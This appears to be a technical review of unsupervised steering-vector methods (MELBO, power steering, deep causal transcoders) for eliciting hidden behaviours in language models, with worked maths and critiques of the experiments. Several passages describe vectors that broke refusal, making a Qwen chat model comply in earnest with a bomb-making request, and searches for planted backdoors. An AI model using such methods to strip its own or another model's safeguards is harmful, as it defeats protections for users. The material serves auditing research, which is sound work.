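Some methods choose layers by how well the behaviour shows up in them. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, make a vector for each layer from examples with and without a behaviour, then use it as a classifier to tell the two kinds apart. They steer only at layers where the classifier has an F1 score above 0.7. (F1 combines the share of its positive calls that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

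This rule will often exclude early layers, because many behaviours are hard to detect there. In *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), a detector of reasoning errors scored 63.1 when it used only how the activations moved. Adding the activations' positions in the first third of the layers raised the score to only 63.7, compared with 75.6 for the middle third, 69.5 for the last third and 74.0 for all 32 layers. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that whether an answer is correct is easiest to detect 56–70% of the way through five models. However, all the layers tested were past the halfway point, so this result is little evidence about early layers.

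A layer where a behaviour is easy to detect isn't necessarily the best place to change it. A model can't represent its decision to refuse before it has worked out what the user is asking for, so a classifier for refusal may detect nothing at layer 7. Changing the activations there can still alter how the model interprets the request, and therefore whether it decides to refuse some layers later. CAA needs a layer where the behaviour already shows in the activations, while an unsupervised search needs only a direction that later layers respond to and enough layers for the response to develop.

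## How can a perturbation be found without naming the behaviour first?

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack optimises a vector of fixed length to cause a large change at the target layer. This requires a prompt but no example of a good answer. He calls the general problem mechanistically eliciting latent behaviours (MELBO), and other researchers also use that name for his method.

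### The objective

In the simplest case, with one prompt, the search measures how far the vector moves the target-layer activations at each token position, squares these distances and adds them up. The general form is

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(v) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖v‖ = R

where

- v is the steering vector, and R, the radius, is the length it must have;
- i numbers the prompts, and t runs over the token positions that the researcher has chosen to count in prompt i;
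- Zᵢₜ(v) is the list of activations at the target layer, for prompt i and position t, when the vector is on, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same list when it is off;
- ‖ ‖ means the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares;
- p and q are settings that change the shape of the objective.

The setting p controls how strongly the search favours a large change at a few token positions over smaller changes at many. Suppose one vector changes the activations by 3 at each of two positions, while another changes them by 4 at only one. With p = 2, the first vector scores 3² + 3² = 18 and the second scores 4² = 16. With p = 4, the first scores 3⁴ + 3⁴ = 162 and the second scores 4⁴ = 256, so the search favours the second. Mack found that 4 was high enough, and that larger values tended to give vectors that either had little effect or produced gibberish.

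Mack sets q either to 1, which leaves the inner sum as it is, or to p, which takes its p-th root. With a single prompt, both choices have the same best vector, but taking the root can help the search get started. The search begins with a random vector, which usually changes the target layer very little. If it changes one position by 0.1 and p = 4, the score is 0.0001 and its slope is only 0.004, which gives the search very little guidance. Taking the fourth root raises the slope to 1.

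With several prompts, q also affects whether the search favours a large change on one prompt or smaller changes on many. Suppose there are ten prompts with one counted position each, and p = 2. If q = 1, a vector that produces a change of 10 on one prompt and none on the other nine scores 100, while a vector that produces a change of 3 on all ten scores 90. If q = 2, the scores are 10 and 30. Setting q = 2 therefore looks better for finding vectors that work on many prompts, although Mack mostly trained on a single prompt.

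### The search, step by step

The search improves v by gradient ascent, repeatedly making the small change to v that would raise the score fastest.

1. Run the model on the prompt without steering and store the activations at the target layer.
2. Draw a random vector and scale it to length R.
3. Run the model again with the vector added at the source layer, at every token position, and compute the score.
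4. Work backwards through the slice, the block of layers between source and target, to get the gradient. This is a list of numbers that gives the effect on the score of a small change in each entry of v. The model's weights stay fixed.
5. Move v a small step along the gradient, then rescale it to length R.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the score stops rising, store the vector, and return to step 2 to look for another.

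Without the rescaling in step 5, the search could raise the score just by making v longer, since a longer vector generally causes a larger change. For step 4, Mack uses an optimisation algorithm called AMSGrad to set the size of each update. Adam, a better-known related algorithm, sometimes made the score oscillate at larger values of R, and plain gradient ascent with momentum converged but was very noisy.

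Nothing so far stops the search from finding the same vector twice. Mack therefore usually requires each new vector to be orthogonal (at right angles) to all those already found. After each step, the program removes whatever part of v points along an earlier vector vⱼ:

v → v − Σⱼ ((v · vⱼ) / R²) · vⱼ

and then rescales the result. For example, let R = 2, let the first vector be (2, 0), and suppose the second search has reached (1.2, 1.6). The dot product is 2.4, and dividing by R² gives 0.6, so the program subtracts 0.6 · (2, 0) = (1.2, 0). That leaves (0, 1.6), which it rescales to (0, 2). Mack found the requirement especially useful for getting varied vectors out of larger models, such as the 14-billion-weight Qwen chat model.

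His default source layer is 8, and his default target is eight layers from the end. He suggests an R between 0.1 and 10, a p of 2 or 4, and counting all token positions, though in some experiments he counted only the last few, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn. He presents these values as a subjective impression. The default layers also make the search rather different from model to model, because the vector's effect has to last through 24 layers to reach the target in a 40-layer model but only eight in a 24-layer model. The defaults don't settle the most important choice, R, because the top of its suggested range is a hundred times the bottom.

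### Why the length matters

A toy slice shows what R does. It takes in two numbers, x and y, and puts out

(4 · max(0, x − 1), 0.1 · y)

The first output stays at zero until x passes 1 and then rises steeply. The second responds to y immediately, but weakly. If x and y are both 0 without steering, the steering vector is (x, y), and the search has to divide a fixed length between the two directions.

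| Length R | Change in output from pushing along x | Change from pushing along y | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | y |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | y |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | x |
| 20 | 76 | 2 | x |

At R = 0.5, the search picks y, because no vector that short can get x past its threshold. At R = 2, it picks x, which now has twenty times the effect. The switch happens when R is just above 1. R therefore determines which direction the search finds, as well as the strength of that direction.

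In a language model, pushing along y might slightly change the wording, while pushing along x might change how the model interprets the question. If the vector is too short, the search finds only the change of wording. At R = 20, the search still picks x, but the later layers receive the value 76. If they only received values between 0 and 5 during training, the model may well write nonsense. A vector of intermediate length passes the threshold but still produces values the later layers can handle normally, so the text is both different and fluent.

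For most of the prompts he tried, Mack found an intermediate "Goldilocks" value of R that gave varied and fluent answers. He had worried that as R increased, the model would go straight from no interesting change to gibberish.

Research on activation plateaus offers a possible explanation. A plateau is a region around a model's ordinary activations where small changes have very little effect on later layers. Outside it, the effect grows quickly. If this explanation is right, a good R would be just large enough to leave the plateau, much as x has to pass 1 in the toy slice. This is still a conjecture for Mack's vectors, because his experiments didn't measure where any plateau ended.

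Plateaus would also make it hard to find vectors by studying only very small pushes. In the toy slice, a tiny push along x does nothing, so a method that uses only points near (0, 0) will find y, and lengthening that vector won't turn it into x. Mack tried such a method on the 1.8-billion-weight Qwen model. He computed the directions in which the objective curves upwards most steeply around v = 0, which for p = 2 and q = 1 are the directions where a tiny push changes the target layer most. The first few did nothing interesting at any length, which he took as a sign that the full gradient search was needed. But he tested only one prompt, and Ayyub's later vectors, which also come from the effects of tiny pushes, did change the behaviour of other Qwen models.

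### Choosing R

Mack chose R by hand. In a reply to a reader, he described automatic selection as an important next step and "certainly not a solved problem". Of his suggestions, the one needing the fewest resources was to train a few vectors at each of several lengths R, generate text with them, and measure how varied the texts are. He guessed that variety would stay flat as R increased and then climb steeply. The best R would be where the climb begins, because the very high variety beyond it would probably come from incoherent text. He also suggested fine-tuning a language model to pick R from examples chosen by people, or using many values of R and having a trusted model flag the odd outputs.

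*ARENA4.0 Capstone* tested the first suggestion. It describes a four-day project by two participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, who call themselves newcomers and warn readers to expect errors. They trained 128 vectors on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, using Mack's prompt "How can I make a bomb?" The source layer was about a quarter of the way through the model and the target layer about three quarters. To compare values of R, they turned each answer into a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how much the embeddings differed between vectors. They also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judge whether the answers were comprehensible.

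Variety peaked at an R of 0.7 to 0.75, close to the value the two had preferred from reading the answers. But answers became harder to understand above 0.55, and most were nonsense above roughly 0.9. The peak is a reasonable place to start looking, but some of the variety there comes from broken text, so an auditor who wanted mainly readable answers would probably choose a slightly smaller R.

Above R = 1, variety dropped to a low level and stayed there, even at R = 32, so this part of the graph did not resemble a hockey stick. The researchers attribute this to their method of generating text, which always picked the most probable next token. At high R this produced repetitive answers, which the embedding model rated as similar to one another. The peak may therefore be partly an effect of the sampling method, and might move or disappear if the model picked its tokens at random. The researchers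 also describe the variety score as a "mean cosine similarity", which would be highest when all the answers were alike, but the graph makes sense only if the score measures difference.

The best vector length doesn't carry over between models either. A length of 7, almost ten times the best length for the Llama model, worked well on a Qwen chat model of about the same size. Some of this gap may reflect a difference in the typical size of the models' activations, since neither length is adjusted for this.

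Mack treats an unusually large effect for a vector's length as a sign of an important direction. A long vector can have a large effect along many less important directions, so he suggests that someone with plenty of computing power keep the length, R, small and run the search many times from different starting points. A larger R gives more varied behaviours with less computation, but he expects them to be less meaningful. His newer algorithm includes what he calls a decent heuristic for choosing R.

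### Would a random vector do as well?

The search would be unnecessary if any vector of length R changed the model's behaviour in interesting ways. Mack's random vectors had the same length as his learned ones but mostly produced rephrasings, and he included them in his published code so that readers could check the result. Using equal lengths is the right way to test whether direction matters, but it doesn't show whether longer random vectors would work as well as the learned ones. Mack's impression is that they don't, and that random vectors have no Goldilocks length.

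Giving the toy slice 5,120 inputs instead of two suggests why. A random vector of length 2 then has a typical component of only about 0.03 along x, far below the threshold of 1. Raising that component to 1 would take a vector of length about 72, which would push about as hard along each of the other 5,119 directions and might well disrupt the model before x had any visible effect. The search can find a vector that lies entirely along x, so its length only has to be slightly more than 1.

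This comparison is the main evidence that the objective selects anything meaningful. But Mack judged the vectors by reading the answers, and didn't report how often random and learned vectors changed the behaviour. Most of his learned vectors on the bomb-making prompt also only rephrased the refusal. He trained 32 and singled out four as interesting. A blind comparison of equal numbers of random and learned vectors would show how large the advantage is.

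### Adapters: a push that depends on the input

A steering vector gives every token the same push. Some behaviours may need different pushes at different positions, for example one at a number and another at the word "What". Mack points out that the model's activations may already contain the information needed to choose between them. This is his reason for also training LoRA corrections to the MLP output weights W, which he calls unsupervised steering adapters:

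W′ = W + R · B · Aᵀ

A and B each have r unit-length columns. The search now adjusts A and B instead of v. If x is the MLP's internal activations at a token, the adapter adds R · B · (Aᵀx) to the residual stream.

Here R scales the length of the push instead of fixing it. In the rank-1 case, the length is R · |a · x|, where a is the single column of A, so the push can be close to zero at one token and large at the next. Mack tried other ways of limiting the size of the matrices and found that fixing the column lengths gave the most interesting adapters, though he again calls this a subjective impression. As with vectors, there was often an intermediate R that worked.

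The extra flexibility is a drawback when the search uses a single prompt, because an adapter has more ways to fit details of that prompt. If the MLP's internal list is four times as long as the residual stream, a rank-1 adapter for a model with 5,120 activations per position has 25,600 numbers to set, five times as many as a steering vector. Mack's preliminary impression was that adapters generalised less coherently than vectors. One adapter consistently switched the model into Portuguese on new sums, but the mistakes in the model's reasoning varied with the numbers in the sum.

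### Weaknesses of the search

Gradient ascent only guarantees a local optimum, a vector that no small change would improve. With R = 2 in the two-number toy slice, the best vector is (2, 0), which scores 16 when p = 2 and q = 1. But the search reaches it only if the random starting vector lies within about 60 degrees of the x direction, which happens about one time in three. From almost anywhere else, x is below its threshold and gives no gradient, so the search ends at (0, 2) or (0, −2), with a score of 0.04. Real models respond more smoothly and have many more directions in which the score can rise from a random start, but the search can still miss the strongest effect.

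Mack uses these local optima, hoping that different starting points will lead to different behaviours. But nobody knows how many optima there are or how likely the search is to reach each one. So if 100 vectors fail to bring out a behaviour, this is only weak evidence that the model doesn't have it.

Hand-tuning also makes the successes harder to interpret. In the backdoor experiments, Mack adjusted the settings manually and then trained 100 vectors per model. He had planted the backdoors himself, so he knew what a successful search would look like, but he still missed the subtler one. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would lack that knowledge and might stop tuning too early or give up on settings that would have worked.

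The objective also doesn't measure whether a change is interesting, fluent or consistent across prompts. A vector that makes the model write gibberish can score very well, and only the limit on the vector's length restrains this. A large change at the target layer may not even affect the text, because the last layers can still filter it out. Mack proposes measuring variety and fluency automatically, so that people need to read only the outputs that score well on both. To improve consistency, he suggests training on many prompts and rewarding vectors that change the target layer in a similar direction on all of them. He had held off using larger sets of prompts because they require more computation and he wanted to try out ideas quickly.

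Making the vectors orthogonal does not guarantee that they have different effects, because the constraint applies at the source layer and later layers can turn very different inputs into the same result. Suppose a slice outputs max(0, x − 1) + max(0, y − 1). The vectors (2, 0) and (0, 2) are at right angles, but both give an output of 1, so they have the same effect on every later layer. The effects also overlapped for the two vectors that got Qwen-14B-Chat to comply in earnest with the bomb-making request. Mack compared the changes they caused at the target layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity was 0.52 over all token positions and 0.87 at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Even across all pairs of vectors, the average was 0.25, whereas random vectors would give almost zero.

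A deliberate search for vectors with the same effect, on a Qwen chat model with 2,048 activations per position, found roughly 800 mutually orthogonal vectors that all made the model answer in programming code. They were longer than the original vector, though, and several stopped working when scaled down to its length. Keeping the vector length R fixed may therefore prevent some of this duplication.

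Requiring vectors to be orthogonal can also rule out some worth finding. For example, two behaviours might have directions 45 degrees apart, each with a threshold of 1, in a search with R = 1.2. Once the search has found the first direction, any vector at right angles to it can have a component of at most 0.85 along the second. This is below the threshold, so the second behaviour never appears. Mack suggests dropping the strict requirement at the source layer and instead penalising vectors whose effects at the target layer are similar. The search could then use neighbouring directions, as long as their effects at the target layer differed.

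## Can the layers in between be replaced by a simpler approximation?

The MELBO search can take up to 1,000 steps of gradient ascent to converge, and each step runs the slice forwards and backwards. If a simpler approximation could replace the slice, the search would need less compute, and researchers might be able to find the important directions directly from the approximation. Ayyub replaces the slice with a matrix that describes its response to very small pushes, and Mack uses a small neural network.

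### The response to a very small push

Write Δ(v) for the change in the target-layer activations when a researcher adds v at the source layer. If v is very short, the change is nearly proportional to it:

Δ(v) ≈ J·v

J is the Jacobian, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number at the target layer changes as the j-th number of v increases. In Qwen3-14B, J has 5,120 columns and, for each token position at the target layer, 5,120 rows, so even one position takes about 26 million entries.

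Suppose a tiny model has a Jacobian with rows (2, 2) and (−1, 1). A push of (1, 0) changes the target by (2, −1), which has length 2.24. A push of the same length along (0.71, 0.71) changes it by (2.83, 0), which has length 2.83, the largest possible for a push of that length. A push of the same length in the perpendicular direction, (0.71, −0.71), gives the smallest possible change, with length 1.41.

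Every matrix has directions like these, called its right singular vectors. They have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another. J turns the i-th of them, vᵢ, into a change of length sᵢ, and these lengths, the singular values, come in decreasing order. To see why v₁ has the largest effect, write any push of length 1 as c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where the squares of the c's add up to 1. The changes that J makes from the different vᵢ are also at right angles, so

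‖J·v‖² = c₁²s₁² + c₂²s₂² + …

This is a weighted average of the squared singular values. Its maximum is s₁², which it reaches when the push lies entirely along v₁. So if J replaces the slice, v₁ is the best vector for Mack's objective with one prompt, p = 2 and q = 1.

Researchers use the linear approximation J only to find a direction. They then lengthen the vector and run the full model with it, so J has to identify a direction with a large effect but doesn't have to predict how large the effect will be.

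### Power iteration

Computing all of J is slow. For a Qwen model with 4,096 activations per position, Mack puts the cost at 4,096 backward passes. Ayyub's "power steering" avoids this with power iteration, which only needs products of J with a vector:

1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Run the model forwards and record the activations at the target layer.
3. Compute J·v, the change that a tiny push along v would cause.
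4. Work backwards from that change to the source layer, which gives Jᵀ(J·v). (Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.)
5. Scale the result to length 1, call it v, and return to step 2.

A backward pass gives products with Jᵀ but not with J. Standard software can compute J·v with forward-mode differentiation, but Ayyub uses only backward passes. He computes Jᵀu for a placeholder u, then differentiates the result with respect to u to get J·v. Each round therefore takes one forward and three backward passes.

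Each round multiplies the part of v that lies along vᵢ by sᵢ², so the part along v₁ outgrows the rest. In the tiny model, the squared singular values are 8 and 2, so each round shrinks the part along v₂ to a quarter of its size relative to the part along v₁. Starting from (1, 0), the vector becomes (0.86, 0.51), then (0.75, 0.66), then (0.72, 0.70), which is within one degree of v₁. Convergence is slow if the top two singular values are nearly equal.

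To find several vectors at once, Ayyub runs the same procedure on a block of them, makes them perpendicular again after every round, and separates the individual singular vectors at the end. The block converged in under five rounds on every model and layer pair he tried. He gives the total compute as about 15 forward passes per layer pair, based on five rounds of three products, but the products are backward passes, so the true figure is somewhat higher. It is still low enough to search every pair of layers in a model, which took about half an hour per prompt for Qwen3-8B on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

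The target layer may have little effect on the strongest vector. With layer 14 of Qwen3-8B as the source, the strongest vectors for target layers 19 and 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

Power iteration can't determine the sign of a vector. J·(−v) is J·v with every sign reversed, so v and −v cause changes of equal length. One might make the model comply while the other makes it refuse more firmly, so researchers have to try both. The procedure also becomes unreliable for later vectors. Ayyub found that the singular values are nearly equal after about the fifth, and when two singular values are equal, any blend of their vectors fits as well as the originals. Some later vectors were still useful. His best single-prompt vector for corrigibility was number 9, counting from 0, so a larger response at the target layer doesn't mean a more useful vector.

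A more basic limitation is that J describes the slice only at a push of zero, so it misses any direction in which a push has no effect until it passes a threshold, like x in the toy slice. Ayyub acknowledges a related limitation. Because singular vectors are by construction directions the network already amplifies, he thinks the method may only strengthen behaviours the model already tends towards, and he expects MELBO to find less predictable ones.

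### Deep causal transcoders

Mack's small network, called a deep causal transcoder (DCT), rests on the hypothesis that many high-level behaviours, including those auditors care about, depend on shallow circuits, which have few steps even if many layers lie between them. In his two-step example, an early layer writes "the user is asking for harmful information" into the residual stream. Some layers later, another component reads this and, if the signal is strong enough, writes "refuse the request". A backdoor could work the same way, with "the trigger is present" leading to "do the bad thing". Mack suggests that the effects of these circuits last across layers, while the effects of less important features fade.

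If so, a network with one hidden layer should imitate the slice reasonably well:

Δ(R·θ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ · σ(vᵢ·θ) · uᵢ

Here θ is a push of length 1, which R stretches to the length actually used, and Δ is now the change at the target layer averaged over token positions and prompts. Each term of the sum is one circuit:

- vᵢ is its input direction at the source layer, and the dot product vᵢ·θ measures how far the push goes along it;
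- σ is the gate, a fixed function that turns this number into a response;
- αᵢ is the strength of the circuit, and is never negative;
- uᵢ is its output direction, the change it causes at the target layer.

The input directions serve as steering vectors. Mack acknowledges that the slice also does some computation too deep for this formula to capture, and hopes it is small, particularly after averaging. He advises against very long slices for this reason, and because a model may erase or reuse directions in its residual stream along the way.

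The obvious way to fit the network would be to try many random pushes and adjust it until it predicted their effects. But a random push in thousands of dimensions is almost at right angles to every vᵢ, so each trial would reveal very little. Mack instead matches the derivatives of the slice at zero, by minimising

L = Σₖ (1/k!) · ‖Rᵏ·Tₖ − T̂ₖ‖²

T₁ is the Jacobian. T₂ is the Hessian, which describes how the slopes change as the push grows, and later terms describe finer curvature. T̂ₖ is the small network's equivalent of Tₖ. R sets the weight of each term. At R = 0.1, the first three derivatives are multiplied by 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so the fit depends mostly on the Jacobian. At R = 10, they are multiplied by 10, 100 and 1,000, so the fit depends mostly on the high-order terms, which Mack expects to be noisy.

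### What each gate can recover

Mack tried three gates. The last column of this table assumes an ideal case in which the slice has exactly the shallow form above.

| Gate σ(x) | Response at x = 1 | Response at x = −1 | What it fits | When it recovers the true directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (linear) | 1 | −1 | Jacobian | If they are exactly perpendicular |
| x² (quadratic) | 1 | 1 | Hessian | If no two are too similar |
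| eˣ − 1 (exponential) | 1.72 | −0.63 | Derivatives of every order | No known guarantee |

With the linear gate, the best fit is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian J. The input directions are the right singular vectors vᵢ. The output directions are the left singular vectors, which are the changes J·vᵢ scaled to length 1. This version therefore finds the same vectors as power steering would for the same averaged slice.

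A weakness of using the Jacobian's singular vectors is that they are always perpendicular, while the directions a model uses may not be. Suppose the true input directions are (1, 0), for "this request is harmful", and (0.6, 0.8), for "this request asks for instructions". They overlap, as the two ideas plausibly would. If each has strength 1 and their outputs are perpendicular, the Jacobian has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Its right singular vectors are (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89), neither of which is a true direction. The first has equal components along both true directions, and the second has components of equal size but opposite sign.

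The Jacobian doesn't contain enough information to do better, because many different sets of directions multiply out to the same matrix. A set of perpendicular directions also can't have more members than there are activations, which is 4,096 for this model. Researchers who think models compute with overlapping features expect far more features than that.

Fitting the Hessian avoids this problem. The Hessian is a three-dimensional table of numbers, and there can be only one way to break such a table into simple parts, even when the directions overlap. According to Mack, one known algorithm is guaranteed to recover on the order of d^1.5 randomly placed directions in a model with d activations, or about 262,000 for d = 4,096. But its running time grows roughly as the sixth power of d, so it is too slow to use in practice. Mack instead simplifies a faster method. The original method is guaranteed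 to work only for far fewer than d directions, and his simplified version has no guarantee. The quadratic gate also leaves the sign of each direction undetermined, because (−x)² = x².

The exponential gate responds differently to x and −x, so it does determine the sign. Its derivatives are non-zero at every order, so the fit uses all the information the derivatives contain about the slice. Mack thinks this plausibly brings the result closer to the model's own directions, but only his experiments support that.

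### How the exponential version relates to MELBO

Fitting derivatives of every order sounds impossibly expensive, but with the exponential gate they add up to something simple. Mack shows that if R is small enough for the derivatives at zero to reproduce the slice, minimising L amounts to maximising

Σᵢ αᵢ · uᵢ·Δ(R·vᵢ) − ½ · Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼ · (uᵢ·uⱼ) · (exp(vᵢ·vⱼ) − 1)

The first sum rewards input directions that cause a large change at the target layer. The second penalises pairs of circuits whose input directions and output directions are both similar. For a given vᵢ, the best uᵢ points the same way as the change vᵢ causes, and the product uᵢ·Δ(R·vᵢ) is then the length of that change. Training a transcoder with a single circuit therefore means searching for the vector of length R that changes the target layer most, as MELBO does with p = 2.

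MELBO still measures the size of the change at each position and prompt before adding up the sizes, while the transcoder averages the changes first. If a vector changes some activation by +3 on one prompt and by −3 on another, MELBO squares each change and gives 9 + 9 = 18, while the transcoder gives zero. The transcoder thus favours vectors that have the same effect everywhere. Mack expects MELBO's method to give more variety and slightly less generalisation, but hasn't compared the two systematically.

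The argument fails for the toy slice with a threshold. All derivatives of its first output, 4 · max(0, x − 1), are zero at x = 0, so x has no effect on a loss built from them, however many orders it includes. The maximisation formula doesn't have this problem, because it uses the real change at distance R. The two are therefore not equivalent beyond the threshold, and Mack runs the maximisation, which can detect changes there.

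He calls his algorithm orthogonalised gradient iteration. It trains all the vectors together:

1. Start with approximate singular vectors of the Jacobian.
2. Adjust the input directions so that they are perpendicular.
3. Replace each uᵢ with Δ(R·vᵢ), the change that vᵢ causes.
4. Replace each vᵢ with the gradient of uᵢ·Δ(R·vᵢ), the direction in which that product rises fastest.
5. Scale everything to length 1, and repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times.
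6. Solve for the strengths αᵢ.

The algorithm leaves out the penalty term and relies on step 2 to keep the vectors different from one another. Step 4 comes after step 2, so the final vectors may not be perpendicular. If the slice were linear, steps 3 and 4 would multiply by J and Jᵀ, so the procedure closely resembles power iteration at distance R instead of at zero.

Mack reports that the method learns 512 vectors for a 7-billion-weight model and one prompt in about 30 seconds on a single H100 graphics processor. Ten rounds of 512 vectors take 5,120 backward passes, slightly more than computing the same model's full Jacobian. Much of the speedup over MELBO, the original search, comes from running the vectors in parallel and replacing them outright in each round instead of moving them in small steps.

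#### Choosing the length

The linear and quadratic versions don't need R during training, but the exponential one does. Mack makes R large enough that the slice stops behaving linearly. He draws random directions v, measures how far the real changes Δ(R·v) depart from the linear predictions R·J·v, and increases R until the total squared departure reaches 0.5. The same threshold worked for several models of about 7 billion weights, as long as the slice was ten layers long.

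The rule failed on a version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained to resist harmful requests. It gave R = 0.21, but vectors of that length had no meaningful effect, and Mack had to raise R fourfold, to 0.84, to get one. Such failures can be expected because the rule relies on random directions, which mostly miss the ones the model uses. It detects the length at which a typical direction's effect becomes non-linear, and Mack has to assume that this length is roughly the same for the important directions.

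#### Evidence for shallow circuits

Under the hypothesis, the output directions uᵢ mean something too, though MELBO doesn't need them to. Mack tested this on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with harmful requests. He measured the model's score for "Sure" minus its score for "Sorry", so a positive difference is a sign that the model is about to comply. If an output direction represents the decision to refuse, removing it from the model should raise this difference. Removing single output directions gave −3.91 on average and 1.73 at best. Removing the average of many output directions gave 2.55, while removing the average of the matching input directions gave 7.30. So the output directions are related to refusal, but less than the input directions are. Mack suggests that they capture side effects of the decision rather than the decision itself.

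The slice of layers used in the search may not need to get longer for deeper models. Mack trained a transcoder on layers 10 to 20 of a 64-layer Qwen model with 32 billion weights, and got results that looked similar to those from the 32-layer model. He bases this mainly on a couple of hours of experimenting and on reading the outputs.

In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) provide an outside test of transcoders, though far from the early layers. They trained 256 vectors over the last five layers of three chat models, then picked the best vector for each of several tones and debating styles. They measured how much steering raised the probability that a classifier reading the final layer assigned to the intended style. For single styles, the transcoder vectors beat CAA in three of five comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The researchers' own method, which trains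 a classifier on labelled examples and pushes activations along its gradient, did best in all five. The transcoder result is respectable for vectors trained without labels, although the researchers did use labels to choose among the 256.

### Averaging over many texts

A Jacobian computed on one prompt may describe only that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced an average over many texts, which Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write as

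J = average over texts and positions p of Σ_{p′ ≥ p} ∂h(final, p′) / ∂h(source, p)

The fraction is the Jacobian from the source layer at position p to the final layer at position p′. The sum runs over p and all later positions because a change at one token can affect only that token and those after it.

Researchers can use this matrix to calculate the effects of steering towards a particular word. If wₜ is the fixed list of numbers used to score token t at the end of the model, then gₜ = Jᵀ·wₜ is the direction at the source layer that raises the score of t fastest, averaged over texts. Steering along gₛ, the direction for another token s, should change the score of t in proportion to gₜ·gₛ / ‖gₛ‖. For example, steering towards "dog" should raise the score of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

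Murphy and Brostow checked these predictions on 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion weights. They steered each model towards 300 words, one at a time, and recorded the changes in the probabilities of other words. They compared the predicted and measured changes using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two lists rank their items in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The mean correlation across the models was 0.70, compared with 0.01–0.04 when they shuffled the words. In 18 of the models, the word they steered towards became the most probable of 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time.

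The rank correlation of 0.70 is surprisingly high for a linear approximation, because the pushes were large. Each was as long as a typical residual stream vector at that layer. But a rank correlation doesn't measure whether the approximation gets the size of the effects right, and 0.70 is still well below the 1 that a perfect ranking would give. Predicting which words become more likely is easier than predicting whether a model will refuse or start reasoning step by step.

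The result is also weak evidence about early layers, because Murphy and Brostow steered 53% of the way through each model, with the final layer as the target. A push at layer 7 of 40 passes through far more layers, each of which can add its own departure from linearity. The closest thing to evidence from earlier layers is another of their experiments, which carried word directions from one model into another. At 20–33% depth, the side effects of the carried directions had a correlation of 0.85–0.86 with those of the second model's own directions. Different models' Jacobians therefore agree at that depth, but they could still predict the real effects poorly.

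Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts can hide directions that matter only for rare behaviours. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed the singular vectors of the averaged Jacobian at layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, using 1,000 prompts. The singular values fell off quickly, so a small number of source-layer directions accounted for most of the effect on the output. They call the remaining directions "quiet" and warn that a quiet direction may still matter in some contexts. For example, a direction with a slope of 10 on the 1% of texts that contain a backdoor's trigger, and 0 on all others, would have an average slope of only 0.1 and rank near the bottom.

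Ayyub tried a smaller average in the corrigibility experiment, adding up the Jacobians of 32 prompts. The resulting vectors performed about as well as those from a single prompt, so using more prompts did not visibly improve generalisation.

### Is the linear version enough?

Mack concludes that linear methods find worse vectors than non-linear ones. Ayyub concludes that his linear method does about as well as MELBO. Their experiments differ in almost every respect:

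| | Mack | Ayyub |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen3-14B |
| Source and target layers | 10 and 20 | 7 and 32 |
| Behaviour | Complying with harmful requests | Accepting correction and shutdown |
| Training prompts | 2 to 16 | 1 |
| Vectors per method | 512 | 12 |
| Linear method compared with | Quadratic and exponential transcoders | MELBO |
| Measure | Score of "Sure" minus score of "Sorry" | Score gap between two answer letters, and share of corrigible answers |
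| Tested on | 100 requests not used for training or selection | 120 questions, also used for selection |

In Mack's experiment, the best vector from the exact Jacobian scored about −6, which means the model still leaned towards refusing. The quadratic and exponential transcoders scored about 8, and so did a second linear method, which he had included as an approximation that needs less compute. This method multiplies the target-layer changes by a random matrix that reduces them to 32 numbers, then takes the right singular vectors of the result. The exponential transcoder scored highest, but its lead over this method was small compared with the gap of about 14 between the two linear methods.

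Mack takes this gap as a sign that forcing the directions to be perpendicular does harm, but the rough method's input directions are also right singular vectors, and so are just as perpendicular as the exact ones. A bug might explain the gap instead. Mack's pseudocode for the exact method assigns the right singular vectors to the outputs and the left ones to the inputs, which reverses his own formula, although his pseudocode for the rough method assigns them correctly. If his program contained the same swap, the exact method would have steered with output directions at the source layer, and its low score would not be evidence about linear methods. The pseudocode alone doesn't show whether this happened, but readers could check the published code.

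The other three methods score similarly because Mack starts the quadratic and exponential searches from the vectors that the rough linear method has already found. He recommends trying the rough linear method first when looking for a single behaviour that the prompts are likely to bring out, so he and Ayyub hardly disagree about that task.

Ayyub states his conclusion more strongly than his evidence supports. He ran both methods on the same model only for corrigibility. For arithmetic, he compares his result with one that Mack got from an older Qwen model. He also chose the best of 12 vectors from each method by their scores on the evaluation questions, so both scores partly reflect luck, whereas Mack chose his vectors on a separate set of requests. However, Ayyub found that the MELBO and power steering vectors were much more similar than would be expected by chance, which is hard to explain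 unless both methods respond to some of the same structure. His slice was also 25 layers long, and the linear method should have done badly there if non-linear effects built up steadily with depth.

Corrigibility and refusal may also be easy cases. A model that is close to choosing either of two answers can switch after a small push, and the Jacobian is accurate for small pushes. On stories, roleplay and code, Ayyub's vectors mostly changed the style or formatting. The interesting directions on such prompts may only have an effect when the push exceeds some threshold, or there may be few to find. He didn't run MELBO on these prompts, so we can't tell which. Mack also found nothing interesting in a single-prompt test of tiny pushes.

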